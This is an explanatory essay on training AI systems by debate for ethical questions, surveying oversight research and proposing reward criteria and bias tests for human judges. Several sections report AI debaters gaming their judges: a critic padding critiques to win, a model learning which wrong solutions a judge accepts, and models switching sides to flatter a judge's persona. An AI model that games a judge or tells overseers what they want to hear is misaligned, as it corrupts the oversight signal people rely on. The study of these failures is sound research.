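# What human judges should reward in AI debates on ethical questions

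## How AI debate works and why ethical questions lack an answer key

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for a person to check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for different answers to a question. A human judge reads the debate and decides which did better, and her decision becomes the reward that trains them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since tested it mostly on questions with known answers, such as who committed the crime in a detective story or whether a solution to a math problem is right.

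Ethical questions have no answer key. Nobody can look up whether it is wrong to buy farmed fish, for example, so whoever sets up the debate has to choose what the judge rewards. She might reward the debater who persuades her, the one who argues more soundly, or the one who is more candid about doubt. A rule that specifies which feature of a debate earns reward is called a criterion.

### The debate game

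The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

The judge also needs instructions, which are in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest that the winner should be the debater "who said the most useful true thing".

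In their version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign sides instead, so that one debater has to defend the wrong answer. The fish example also uses assigned sides. Debater A argues that buying farmed fish is wrong, and debater B argues that it isn't. The judge starts with a credence (a degree of confidence between 0 and 1) of 0.4 in A's answer. This number and all the numbers about fish below are invented.

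Step 5 makes the game zero-sum, so if the judge's decision gives A +1, it gives B −1. Neither debater can gain by going easy on the other, so each has a reason to expose the faults in the other's case. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but saw that the two could collude on a pair of lies that fit together, because the trainer has no prior definition of honesty on which to base the reward.

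Training works by self-play, which is also how the program AlphaZero learned Go. One model plays both sides, and after the judge decides each debate, the training algorithm makes the winning moves more likely. As one side improves, the other faces a harder opponent. A human judge is slow and expensive, so a second model can learn to predict her decisions and replace her in most debates. The reward then reflects her good and bad habits even in debates she never reads. After training, the system can skip the debate by stopping at step 2 and giving its answer.

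Debate can encourage honesty even though it rewards winning. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge doesn't need to compare the two places on weather, cost and beaches. If both debaters are strong, each has picked the line of argument most likely to win, so the result on that line is evidence about all the lines they left out.

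Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't recount them, but she can make Alice give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, check that they add up to the total, and ask Bob which half is wrong. After about twenty halvings, the dispute is over a single number, which the judge can test herself. In the idealized mathematics of the 2018 paper, a judge who never makes a mistake but can do only quick (polynomial-time) computations can use debate to settle any problem in the class PSPACE, meaning any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If she only checks one system's answer, she can settle only problems in the class NP, which computer scientists believe to be much smaller.

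Human judges in a debate depend on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Whether it holds in a given setting has to be tested, and their own first test was small. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two players who could see the whole image chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit fixed in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. When the false digit was not fixed in advance, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. The players were search algorithms with full access to the judge, so these results are weak evidence about debates that involve language or people.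 Experimenters need known answers to count how often honesty wins, and in this test every image had a label.

### Advice today, training tomorrow

A judge's decision can do two jobs, and it is easy to run them together.

Debate's first role is to inform the judge. For example, a judge who is wondering whether to have fish tonight reads both cases and then decides. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate in this role, as a way to get advice safely from highly capable systems. If a debater misleads the judge, the result is one poor decision, which she can revisit next week.

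The second is to train the debaters. The shopper's decision about fish then affects how the system argues about other questions. The training algorithm receives only the reward, not what she meant to encourage. Suppose A tells her two relevant things about fish farms that she hadn't known, while B mostly praises her good sense. Her credence moves from 0.4 to 0.45, so her answer to the question is still no. If the reward follows her answer, B wins and praise becomes more likely in the next debate. If the reward follows relevant new information, A wins instead. She has the same information under either rule, but the two rules would produce very different debaters.

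A model is gaming a criterion when it raises its measured reward without providing what the criterion was meant to secure. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as judge. When the model worked alone and earned reward for solutions the judge accepted, its reward kept rising while its share of correct answers fell, because it was learning which wrong solutions the judge would accept. Adding a critic that earned reward for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong kept the judge able to tell right from wrong solutions for much longer, and peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher.

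That is encouraging for debate, but before the researchers capped the length of the critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. They think hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless something restrains the players. Human judges can be swayed too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found in a detective-story experiment that slanted rhetoric shifted decisions 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used it.

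Kenton and colleagues could observe the gaming because mathematics problems have answers. They used those answers only to measure results, not for training, in order to imitate tasks that have no answers. Their list of such tasks includes "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs." In an ethical debate, the experimenter would see only the rising reward, which could look the same whether the debater was getting better at reasoning or at flattery.

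### Which parts of the fish question anyone could check

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, where "accuracy" means agreement with facts the experimenters already had. Neither the judge nor the experimenter has the answer to the fish question.

The question is partly factual and partly moral. The factual parts include whether fish can suffer, how farms keep and kill them, and whether one fewer purchase changes how many fish a farm raises. The moral parts include how much a fish's suffering counts against a person's dinner, and whether it is wrong to join in a harmful practice if abstaining would change nothing.

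A numerical example shows how much the split between factual and moral questions matters. Suppose the judge starts with credence 0.8 that farmed fish suffer. If they do, her credence that buying them is wrong is 0.5, and if they don't, she sees nothing wrong with it. Her overall credence that buying them is wrong is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Even if debater A then proves beyond all doubt that farmed fish suffer, that credence rises only to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Only a moral argument can move her from there.

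Some questions mix facts and values. Whether fish can suffer, for example, depends partly on what one counts as suffering. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) point out that values are too entangled with facts about the world to separate cleanly when building a model of human values. Still, a rough split helps an experimenter identify which parts of a debate she might one day be able to grade.

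It also shows a weakness in the 2018 argument for honesty. The debate about primes ended at a number that the judge could test. Irving and Askell say that useful experiments need some facts the judge can check, and that debating a coin flip only the debaters have seen is pointless. If B misstates how farms kill their fish, A can produce the record and win, but no record could refute a claim that a fish's pain counts for a thousandth of a person's. A can legitimately argue that this claim fits badly with other things the judge believes. But then the judge is testing the claim against their own convictions, which the debate was supposed to improve. Lying may well be harder than refuting a lie, but it isn't obvious that a claim like B's can be a lie at all.

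Many moral questions have agreed answers, but experimenters would learn little by testing judges on them. In a talk at the EA Global conference in London in 2018, Askell listed what a good test of judges needs, including a verifiable answer and a plausible false one. Without a plausible false answer, judges look skilled only because the question was easy. Moral questions tend to lack one of the two. Nearly everyone agrees that torturing a fish for fun is wrong, and no judge needs a debate to see it. When a question is hard enough for a debate to help, people usually disagree about the answer.

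Proponents of debate at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) what a developer would have to show before trusting a system trained by debate. One assumption is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. The sketch covers questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements.

The trouble with that assumption came up again when Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tried to make debate work with a judge who makes mistakes. He supposes that human answers are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which, and lets the debater attacking a claim overwrite human answers up to that fraction. A claim then survives only if its support doesn't depend on a few possibly mistaken judgements. In the comments, Wei Dai asked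 how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions we care about have no known true answers to compare with. Irving replied that more expertise and time sometimes yield more accurate answers, which gives some idea of ε, and that otherwise one could raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. He called the second option not "amazing". The first is more promising, but on the moral half of the fish question it assumes that more time and expertise bring people closer to the right answer. That may be true, but no experiment with an answer key can show it.

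### Values "corrected by reflection" and judges with biases

Instead of a list of correct answers, Irving and Askell start from human values, which they describe roughly as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and allowing for differences between groups. They leave open whether some actions are good in a universal sense that most people today would fail to recognize, but they note that this kind of goodness can't yet be used as a training target.

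The correction matters because people's first answers are often poor. They come from quick intuition, carry biases such as favoritism toward one's own group, and may rest on ignorance. The goal is the answer a person would give if her biases were pointed out and she had all the knowledge and time she wanted. Irving and Askell are wary of their own definition. They doubt that real people have a tidy set of values underneath their errors, and they expect some disagreements to remain after any amount of reflection.

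Debate is supposed to supply some of that correction by letting an opponent point out the bias, but whether it does depends on how the judge responds. Appeals to a prejudice will fail if the judge drops it once someone shows it to her, but succeed if she enjoys hearing it confirmed. Irving and Askell write that the best debater for the second kind of judge "might be quite malicious". They suspect that debate improves judgement above some threshold of judging ability and worsens it below that threshold. They offer this as an intuition, and say they don't know which side of the threshold people are on.

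The fish judge starts at 0.4, leaning toward B. In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If her belief bias is strong, she will find B's weak arguments sound and A's sound arguments strained, and training will pass her bias on to the debaters. Irving and colleagues raised this worry in 2018, asking whether people can be argued out of moral sentiments that were wrong from the start. They listed debates on moral questions with biased judges as a future experiment.

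Irving and Askell describe one way to make progress without an answer key. In one study, economists sent employers about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving them white-sounding or African American-sounding names, and the names affected how often employers replied. Nobody knows which of those applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't decide it. An experimenter can therefore catch a judge's mistake without knowing the right answer.

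### Four questions to ask of any criterion

Anyone setting a criterion for ethical debates has to answer four questions. The original instruction, to reward the most useful true statement, illustrates each one.

1. What does the criterion aim at? The 2018 instruction aims at truth and usefulness. That is clear enough for how farms kill fish. For how much a fish's pain matters, someone still has to say what would make a statement true.
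2. Can a judge observe it? She can tell that she has changed her mind. She can't tell just by looking inward whether the argument deserved to change it, and a criterion she can't observe gets replaced in practice by something she can, such as how convinced she feels.
3. What would a debater do if it maximized this criterion and nothing else? Under the 2018 instruction it would say whatever strikes this judge as true and useful. With a careful judge that comes close to honesty. With one who leans toward B, it could mean telling her what she already thinks.
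4. How would failure show? On a mathematics problem accuracy drops and the experimenter sees it. On the fish question she needs some other sign, and the likeliest is a reward that changes with something that ought to make no difference, as the employers' replies changed with the name on the résumé.

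## Rewarding the side the judge agrees with at the end

The simplest criterion is the judge's verdict, meaning her answer to the moral question after the debate. The AI that argued for that answer gets the reward.

### Turning an answer into a reward

Suppose the fish judge reports a credence of 0.40 that buying farmed fish is wrong, reads the debate, and then reports 0.55. (All the numbers about fish are again invented.) The experimenter could use those reports in several ways:

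- She could pay for the verdict. Since 0.55 is more than half, the judge's answer is "wrong", so A gets +1 and B gets −1.
- She could pay each side its share of the final credence, which gives A 0.55 and B 0.45.
- She could pay for the change in credence, which gives A +0.15 and B −0.15.

When Kenton and colleagues trained their model on mathematics, they asked the AI judge for eight independent decisions on each solution and rewarded each player with its share of the votes. A player with six votes got 0.75 and its opponent got 0.25. The two rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, which doesn't change how either player should play.

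Another measure is the change in log-odds. The odds of a claim are the credence in it divided by the credence in its opposite, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The judge's odds went from 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.67 to 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22, so the debate multiplied them by about 1.83, and ln 1.83 ≈ 0.61. If she updates by the rules of probability, the multiplier measures how strongly the arguments favored A, whatever she believed beforehand. Equally strong arguments would take another judge from 0.10 to 0.17, or from 0.80 to 0.88. Those gains in credence are about half of the first judge's 0.15, but the change in log-odds is 0.61 in each case.

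Log-odds are awkward near certainty. Moving a judge from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth 2.31, nearly four times as much as the whole fish debate, yet few people could say how those two credences differ. If a judge reports a credence of 1, the payment is infinite, so the experimenter would have to cap the reports.

The table shows what A earns for various final credences when the judge starts at 0.40.

| Final credence in "wrong" | Paid by verdict | Paid by final credence | Paid by change in credence | Paid by change in log-odds |
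|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −1 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.44 |
| 0.40 | −1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | −1 | 0.45 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| 0.55 | +1 | 0.55 | +0.15 | +0.61 |

If the experimenter rewards the side the judge agrees with at the end, B wins when the judge's opinion doesn't change. B can therefore win easily by making the debate so confusing that she gives up and keeps her original opinion. A, meanwhile, has reason to gamble. An outrageous argument that raises her confidence in A's side to 0.55 three times in ten, and lowers it to 0.10 otherwise, is worth more to A than a sober one that always brings it to 0.49, which still loses.

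Payment by verdict can also make A's reward depend on an argument that nobody can check against a record. Suppose A proves that farmed fish suffer, which brings this judge only to 0.50, and then adds a moral argument worth another 0.05. The proof alone would have earned a tie, so the win depends on the moral argument. If the experimenter instead pays for the change in credence, two thirds of A's reward comes from the proof, which somebody could check.

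### The head start

When the experimenter assigns sides, rewarding A for the judge's final credence gives it the same reason to push her as far as it can as rewarding it for the change in her credence. The two rewards differ only by her starting credence of 0.40, which no argument can affect once she has reported it.

The judge's starting opinion matters much more when debaters choose their own answers, as Irving and colleagues intended. They saw this freedom as a safeguard because no debater has to lie and nobody is explicitly training a system to deceive. But if the judge starts with a credence of 0.40 in "wrong", a debater that chooses "not wrong" has 0.60 of her credence before it makes any argument. Users of the trained system would then receive the answer that judges were already inclined to accept.

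Rewarding debaters for the change in the judge's credence removes this head start, but it can favor the side she disagrees with. Take a judge who starts at 0.95. Arguments that multiply the odds by 1.83 in favor of her opinion raise her to 0.97, a change of 0.02. Equally strong arguments against her opinion lower her to 0.91, a change of 0.04. A debater facing confident judges would do better by arguing against their opinions. Rewarding the change in log-odds gives both sides the same reward for equally strong arguments, so it looks like the fairest of these measures. But it can't correct for belief bias, because an argument that the judge unfairly discounts moves her less.

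### Why one might pay for agreement anyway

Rewarding the side the judge agrees with at the end leaves the decision to the judge. Irving and Askell want to train systems on people's own values, and the judge's verdict at least reflects her values. If experimenters withheld the reward whenever they thought the judge had fallen for a poor argument, their own values would start to replace hers.

Rewarding the side the judge agrees with also requires no theory of good moral argument, which is convenient because philosophers don't agree on one. They disagree, for example, about whether a strong intuition about a particular case is evidence against a general principle, and anyone who scores arguments has to take a position on that.

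The data are easy to collect, too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Each judge answered true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate. Those two reports are enough to compute every payment in the table, and a session took about 11 minutes.

Finally, each debater has an opponent who can point out when it flatters the judge. The COVID-19 experiment gives some idea of how much an opponent helps, because it compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an assigned answer and nobody argues back. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, 50.7% of judges who had started with the right one switched. In debates, where a second AI defended the right answer, judges who had started with it ended up with the wrong one in 12% to 20% of sessions,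 depending on how confident they had been. Similarly, Carro and colleagues found that debate made human judges more accurate, but found no improvement from a lone adviser.

These are good reasons to have an opponent, but weaker reasons to base the reward on the verdict, because a debater gets the same reward however it won the judge's agreement. Debater A might bring the fish judge to 0.55 with slaughter records and a careful argument about animals' interests. Or it might notice that she thinks of herself as kind, and tell her that kind people gave up farmed fish years ago. A wins in both cases because she reports 0.55.

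### Debaters that choose the judge's side

Sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the listener already believes or wants to hear. The obvious way for a debater to do this is to find out what the judge thinks and argue for it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether language models would do this.

They collected 300 questions without agreed answers. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass the exam. Some were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question several times and in different wordings, and treated a model's consistent answer as its belief. They discarded questions on which any model's answer changed between wordings,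 which left 145.

Next they told a model that its goal was to convince a judge, described the judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote each description, or persona, to clash with the model's own answer. For instance, a model that put duty above retribution would be told that the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. All four models abandoned their own answer far more often when given a judge's persona than when given none. If personas made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

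Expecting an opponent didn't reliably make the models switch less. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less often when they expected to face an opponent than they did in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often.

The experimenters had asked for persuasion, and nobody had trained these models on a judge's verdicts, so the result doesn't show that rewarding verdicts creates sycophancy. But the models could already infer which side a judge would favor and would take that side, so training on verdicts would have an existing behavior to reinforce. Researchers can use the same method to test a trained system without an answer key, by giving it the same moral question with two different descriptions of the judge and checking whether its chosen answer follows the description.

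Hiding the judge's identity would stop a debater from choosing its side to suit her, but over thousands of debates it could still learn what judges on average think about fish. Assigning sides at random removes the choice during training, but somebody must still decide which answer the system gives afterwards. If that is the side that wins more debates, the average judge's opinion again influences the answer.

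The judge in these debates was also a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experimenters told it to be objective and never gave it the personas. The experiment therefore measured which side debaters chose for an imagined judge, but not whether that choice would have helped them with a real one.

All four models won more often when they argued for the side they had endorsed beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying, in the sense of defending what one believes to be false, is harder than refuting a lie. A less encouraging explanation is that the models tended to share the judge's beliefs. The judge tended to pick the same answer to a question whoever was arguing for it. In debates where both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, its consistency averaged 84.5%, on a scale where 50% is the lowest possible score. The experimenters suspect that the judge's prior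 beliefs played a substantial role. The debaters' beliefs also followed common patterns, such as putting the law above a promise. If the judge shared those beliefs, a debater arguing for its own view was usually arguing for the judge's view too, and the advantage may have had little to do with sincerity.

When debaters took turns, the second speaker also won significantly more than half the time in all but one pairing of models. When GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for both sides of a question, it rated those against that model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported, so the arguments that won differed from those that scored well for quality.

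### Rhetoric that people don't notice

Liu and colleagues used human judges in the detective-story experiment that found the 8.6-point shift. They took four stories with known culprits and had AI debaters accuse two different suspects. Then they rewrote one side's speeches by padding them, adding jargon, inserting fallacies, or planting an early claim to anchor the judge's later thinking. They applied each kind of rewrite to the true side in some debates and the false side in others, which made 68 debates. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and received a $0.50 bonus if they named the culprit.

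The 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so we can be fairly confident that there was some effect. Its source is less certain, because none of the four kinds of rewriting had a statistically significant effect alone. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding. The padded speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so they may have deserved part of their advantage.

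The experimenters kept a rewritten debate only if it had moved at least one of six AI judges toward the rewritten side and none away from it. This filter may exaggerate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, but training on verdicts also selects for whatever moves the judge, through a much longer search.

Suppose a debater wins half its debates and receives a reward of +1 for each win and −1 for each loss. An 8.6-point gain from the rhetoric would raise its win rate to about 59% and its average reward from 0 to about 0.17, a difference that a training algorithm can easily pick up. Since the same model plays both sides, both would learn the trick and the advantage would cancel out. Win rates would stay even, so an experimenter who watched only those would not notice that the speeches on both sides had become longer and worse.

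After the judges had decided, the experimenters asked them whether either side had seemed biased. Only 30% correctly identified the rewritten side, and only 11% could name what was wrong with it. Judges who identified the rewritten side chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%). Noticing the bias may help, but judges who distrusted a speech for other reasons may also have been more likely to call it biased.

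People were also more accurate when the true side spoke first (63% against 41%). Each story had a fixed speaking order, and there were only four stories, so the difference could come from the stories themselves. The AI judge, by contrast, favored the second speaker. Experimenters therefore can't correct verdicts with a standard adjustment for speaking order. They would do better to have both sides write at the same time, then show the speeches in one order to some judges and in the reverse order to others.

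### Judges who already hold strong opinions

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to sources debated claims that experts had checked, and the judges could question them between rounds. Debate raised accuracy in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among the mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among the sceptics.

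However, the two groups started only about two points apart in accuracy, so their general views on the pandemic barely affected how well they judged these particular claims. The fish judge's opinion is about the question under debate, which is a harder case.

The judge's initial confidence in the specific claim is the closer comparison. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. Part of that decline is reasonable, because a more confident person should need more evidence to change their mind. But if debaters are rewarded for winning the verdict, a judge's resistance lowers their chance of reward whether or not it is reasonable.

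Judges changed their answer in only about a quarter of debate sessions. Rewarding the side the judge agreed with at the end would therefore have rewarded the side the judge already favored in roughly three sessions out of four. For these claims that was mostly harmless, because judges' first answers were right 63% of the time. On a moral question, nobody knows whether the judge's first answer favors the right side. Rewarding debaters for moving the judge's confidence toward their side would also have favored the true side, since confidence moved toward the truth in about 59% of sessions and the rest includes sessions in which it didn't move.

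### From detective stories to farmed fish

None of these experiments had people judge debates on moral questions, so any conclusion about the fish debate is an extrapolation. The findings about presentation are the safest to apply. Padding and speaking order affect how people read, and there is little reason to expect them to read more carefully when the subject is ethics. The effects could well be larger in moral debates. In the detective study, participants who cited physical evidence to explain their decision were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others, and the moral half of the fish question has no physical evidence.

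It is much less safe to assume that the gains in accuracy would carry over to ethical questions, because debaters often achieved them by citing evidence. In the COVID-19 debates, about two thirds of the transcripts relied on conflicting evidence, while appeals to emotion and attempts to build rapport were rare. Those debaters were also untrained. A debater rewarded over thousands of verdicts might learn that building rapport works better on a question such as how much a fish's pain matters.

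This suggests splitting the verdict where possible. The judge in the fish debate could report her credence that farmed fish suffer separately from her credence that buying them is wrong if they do. The experimenter could compare the first number with what fish biologists conclude from the same evidence, and stop rewarding debaters for moving the judge away from that conclusion. The experimenter would still have to rely on the judge's agreement alone for the second number.

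## Scoring the argument apart from its conclusion

A judge can think that someone argued well and still disagree with them. If she rewards the better argument, debater A can win the fish debate while she goes on thinking that there is nothing wrong with buying farmed fish. She might score each side from 1 to 10, and the experimenter could pay each debater its lead over the other. A 7 for A and a 5 for B would then give A +2 and B −2. (All the numbers about fish are still invented.)

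Scoring an argument apart from its conclusion would let the experimenter reward something besides agreement on the moral half of the question. People who disagree about animals can still agree that an argument contradicts itself or ignores an obvious objection. In the moral debates that Carro and colleagues ran, arguing well and winning did not always go together. But the judge needs to know which features to score, and the experimenter needs a way to tell whether the judge is scoring those features or the conclusion.

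### What the judge would look for

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, combined theories of argument going back to Aristotle into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions. One is overall quality, and the other 14 fall under three headings:

- **Logical quality, or cogency.** An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to draw it.
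- **Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness.** An argument is effective if it persuades its audience. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and good arrangement all contribute.
- **Dialectical quality, or reasonableness.** An argument is reasonable if it helps to resolve the disagreement in a way its audience accepts. That includes rebutting the objections one could anticipate.

The fish judge could work from a shorter list:

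| What she scores | Closest dimension in the taxonomy | What she asks about A's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Local sufficiency | If the premises are true, is buying farmed fish wrong? |
| Support for premises | Local acceptability | Did A give good reason to think that farmed fish suffer? |
| Relevance | Local relevance | Do the slaughter records bear on whether buying is wrong? |
| Response to objections | Global sufficiency | Did A answer B's point that one purchase changes nothing? |
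| Clarity | Clarity | Could she restate the argument in her own words? |

Validity is stricter than sufficiency, because an argument is valid only if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Most everyday arguments only make their conclusions more likely, so the judge would often have to ask instead whether the premises give enough support.

The list omits effectiveness because an argument is effective if it persuades, so rewarding effectiveness would mean rewarding the verdict again. Raters may still find it hard to ignore. When three annotators scored 304 short arguments from debate websites, their scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81. This may be because cogent arguments persuade people, or because people call an argument cogent once it has persuaded them.

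The annotators also disagreed a lot. Even on a three-point scale, all three annotators gave the same score to only 17% to 45% of the arguments, depending on the dimension. Some of that disagreement probably comes from their values. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), by Julia Romberg and colleagues, describes argument quality as subjective, with people of different values and life experiences giving conflicting answers, to some extent even about logical form. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth and Werner, 2020) also found a length bias in the same collection of scored arguments.

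The arguments did worst at answering objections. Only one of the 304 got the top score for it and 231 got the lowest, mostly because the writers hadn't mentioned any objections. Debate makes this easier to score because the opponent supplies the objections. The judge can list B's points and mark which ones A answered. She should also check that A didn't focus on the weak ones.

### Points or comparisons

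Scores on a scale tend to bunch in the middle. Wachsmuth and colleagues first tried a four-point scale, found that annotators rarely used the two ends, and switched to three points. Judges who think equally well of an argument may also score it differently, one giving it a 7 and another a 5. An experimenter can avoid both problems by showing judges two arguments and asking which is better.

The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength *s*. The probability that a judge prefers argument *i* to argument *j* is

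e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)).

One way to score arguments is to set the difference in strength between two of them equal to the natural log of the odds that judges prefer one to the other. If judges prefer one argument three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, so its strength is higher by ln 3 ≈ 1.1. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to comparisons by language models, which judge pairs of arguments on the same topic separately for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality.

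The two arguments in a debate always have opposite conclusions, so the judge's opinion can affect every comparison. Suppose her leaning toward B's conclusion adds 0.5 to the apparent strength of any argument for it. If A and B argue equally well, she will prefer B's argument 62% of the time.

The experimenter could instead compare A's argument with arguments for the same conclusion from other debates about farmed fish, and do the same for B. Any bonus or penalty for the conclusion would then apply to both arguments in each comparison and cancel out. Each debater's reward would be the strength of their argument, measured this way, minus the strength of their opponent's, which keeps the game zero-sum. This method works only if the judge's leaning affects all the arguments for a conclusion about equally, and psychologists have some evidence on whether it does.

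### How conclusions color judgements of logic

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short prose passages, told them to assume that everything in each passage was true, and asked whether a conclusion necessarily followed. In one problem, no addictive things were cheap and some cigarettes were cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although everyone knows that is true.

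The table shows the percentage of students who said that the conclusion followed.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions twice as often as valid arguments with unbelievable ones. For the third experiment, the experimenters rewrote the instructions to stress that students should say yes if and only if the conclusion followed logically. Students were still right only 43% of the time when logic and belief conflicted, compared with 97% when the two agreed.

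Political conclusions have the same effect. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, found that liberals were better at spotting flaws in arguments for conservative beliefs, and conservatives in arguments for liberal ones. The bias also appeared among 1,489 people who had some training in logic just before the test. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023) reports that paying people for correct answers did not remove the bias, so carelessness isn't the whole explanation. An experimenter therefore can't expect to fix the fish judge's scores with clearer instructions, a short course or a bonus.

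The kind of error matters as well as its size. A judge who likes a conclusion might reason less carefully about it, or she might reason just as well but be more willing to call the argument valid. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalyzed 22 studies with 993 participants to separate these possibilities. Overall, believable conclusions made people more willing to call an argument valid, but didn't change how well they could tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The effect varied with people's reasoning ability.

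That is fairly good news for comparing arguments on the same side, since a general readiness to approve of B's conclusion would cancel out. But moral debates are very different from three-line syllogisms, which have a correct answer that a careful reader can work out. A judge deciding whether an analogy is close enough has more room to rely on her own opinion.

### A swap test for the fish debate

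The swap test checks a judge for this bias without an answer key. The experimenter writes matched arguments for opposite conclusions and sees whether the scores depend on the conclusion. The résumé experiment works the same way, but varies the applicant's name.

Here is a matched pair of valid arguments about farmed fish:

- **For A:** Anyone who pays for a practice that causes serious suffering for a small benefit does wrong. Fish farming causes serious suffering for a small benefit. So anyone who pays for fish farming does wrong.
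- **For B:** No one who pays for a practice that feeds many people without serious suffering does wrong. Fish farming feeds many people without serious suffering. So no one who pays for fish farming does wrong.

The experimenter also needs a pair that share a mistake:

- **For A:** Everything that is wrong to buy harms someone. Farmed fish harms someone. So farmed fish is wrong to buy.
- **For B:** Everything that is fine to buy benefits someone. Farmed fish benefits someone. So farmed fish is fine to buy.

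The judge scores the four arguments for validity alone, mixed in with others so that she doesn't notice the pairs. Suppose she gives these scores out of 10:

| | For A | For B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Invalid | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 7 | |

The judge gives an argument 2.5 points for being valid and 2.5 points for reaching B, the conclusion she already favors. A debater could therefore gain as much by arguing for B as by making a valid argument.

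The invalid pair is needed because a judge who gave every argument a 5 would show no bias, but her scores would be useless for training.

The test works best for validity, because the experimenter knows that the arguments in each pair deserve equal scores. If the judge also scores support for the premises, B's higher score might be fair, because the two premises may not be equally plausible. To check, the experimenter can give the same arguments to judges who start at 0.80 in "wrong". If these judges prefer A's version by a similar margin, the gap probably comes from the judges' opinions. If both groups prefer B's version, the experimenter may have written a better argument for B.

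When a second model predicts the judge's scores during training, the experimenter can run thousands of swaps on that model. The swaps are worth repeating as training goes on, because the debaters keep producing kinds of argument that the early tests didn't cover.

### Any moral conclusion follows from something

Even a judge who passed every swap test for validity would face a deeper problem. Validity concerns only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so a debater can make an argument for any conclusion valid by adding a premise. Suppose A has shown only that fish farms are crowded. A can make its argument valid by adding "if fish farms are crowded, then buying farmed fish is wrong". B can do the same with "if fish farms feed many people, then buying farmed fish is not wrong".

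The debaters might even share the premise that if a fish's pain matters as much as a dog's, then buying farmed fish is wrong. A argues that a fish's pain does matter that much, so buying farmed fish is wrong. B argues that buying farmed fish obviously isn't wrong, so a fish's pain can't matter that much. Both arguments are valid, and the judge can choose between them only by deciding whose other premise she finds more believable.

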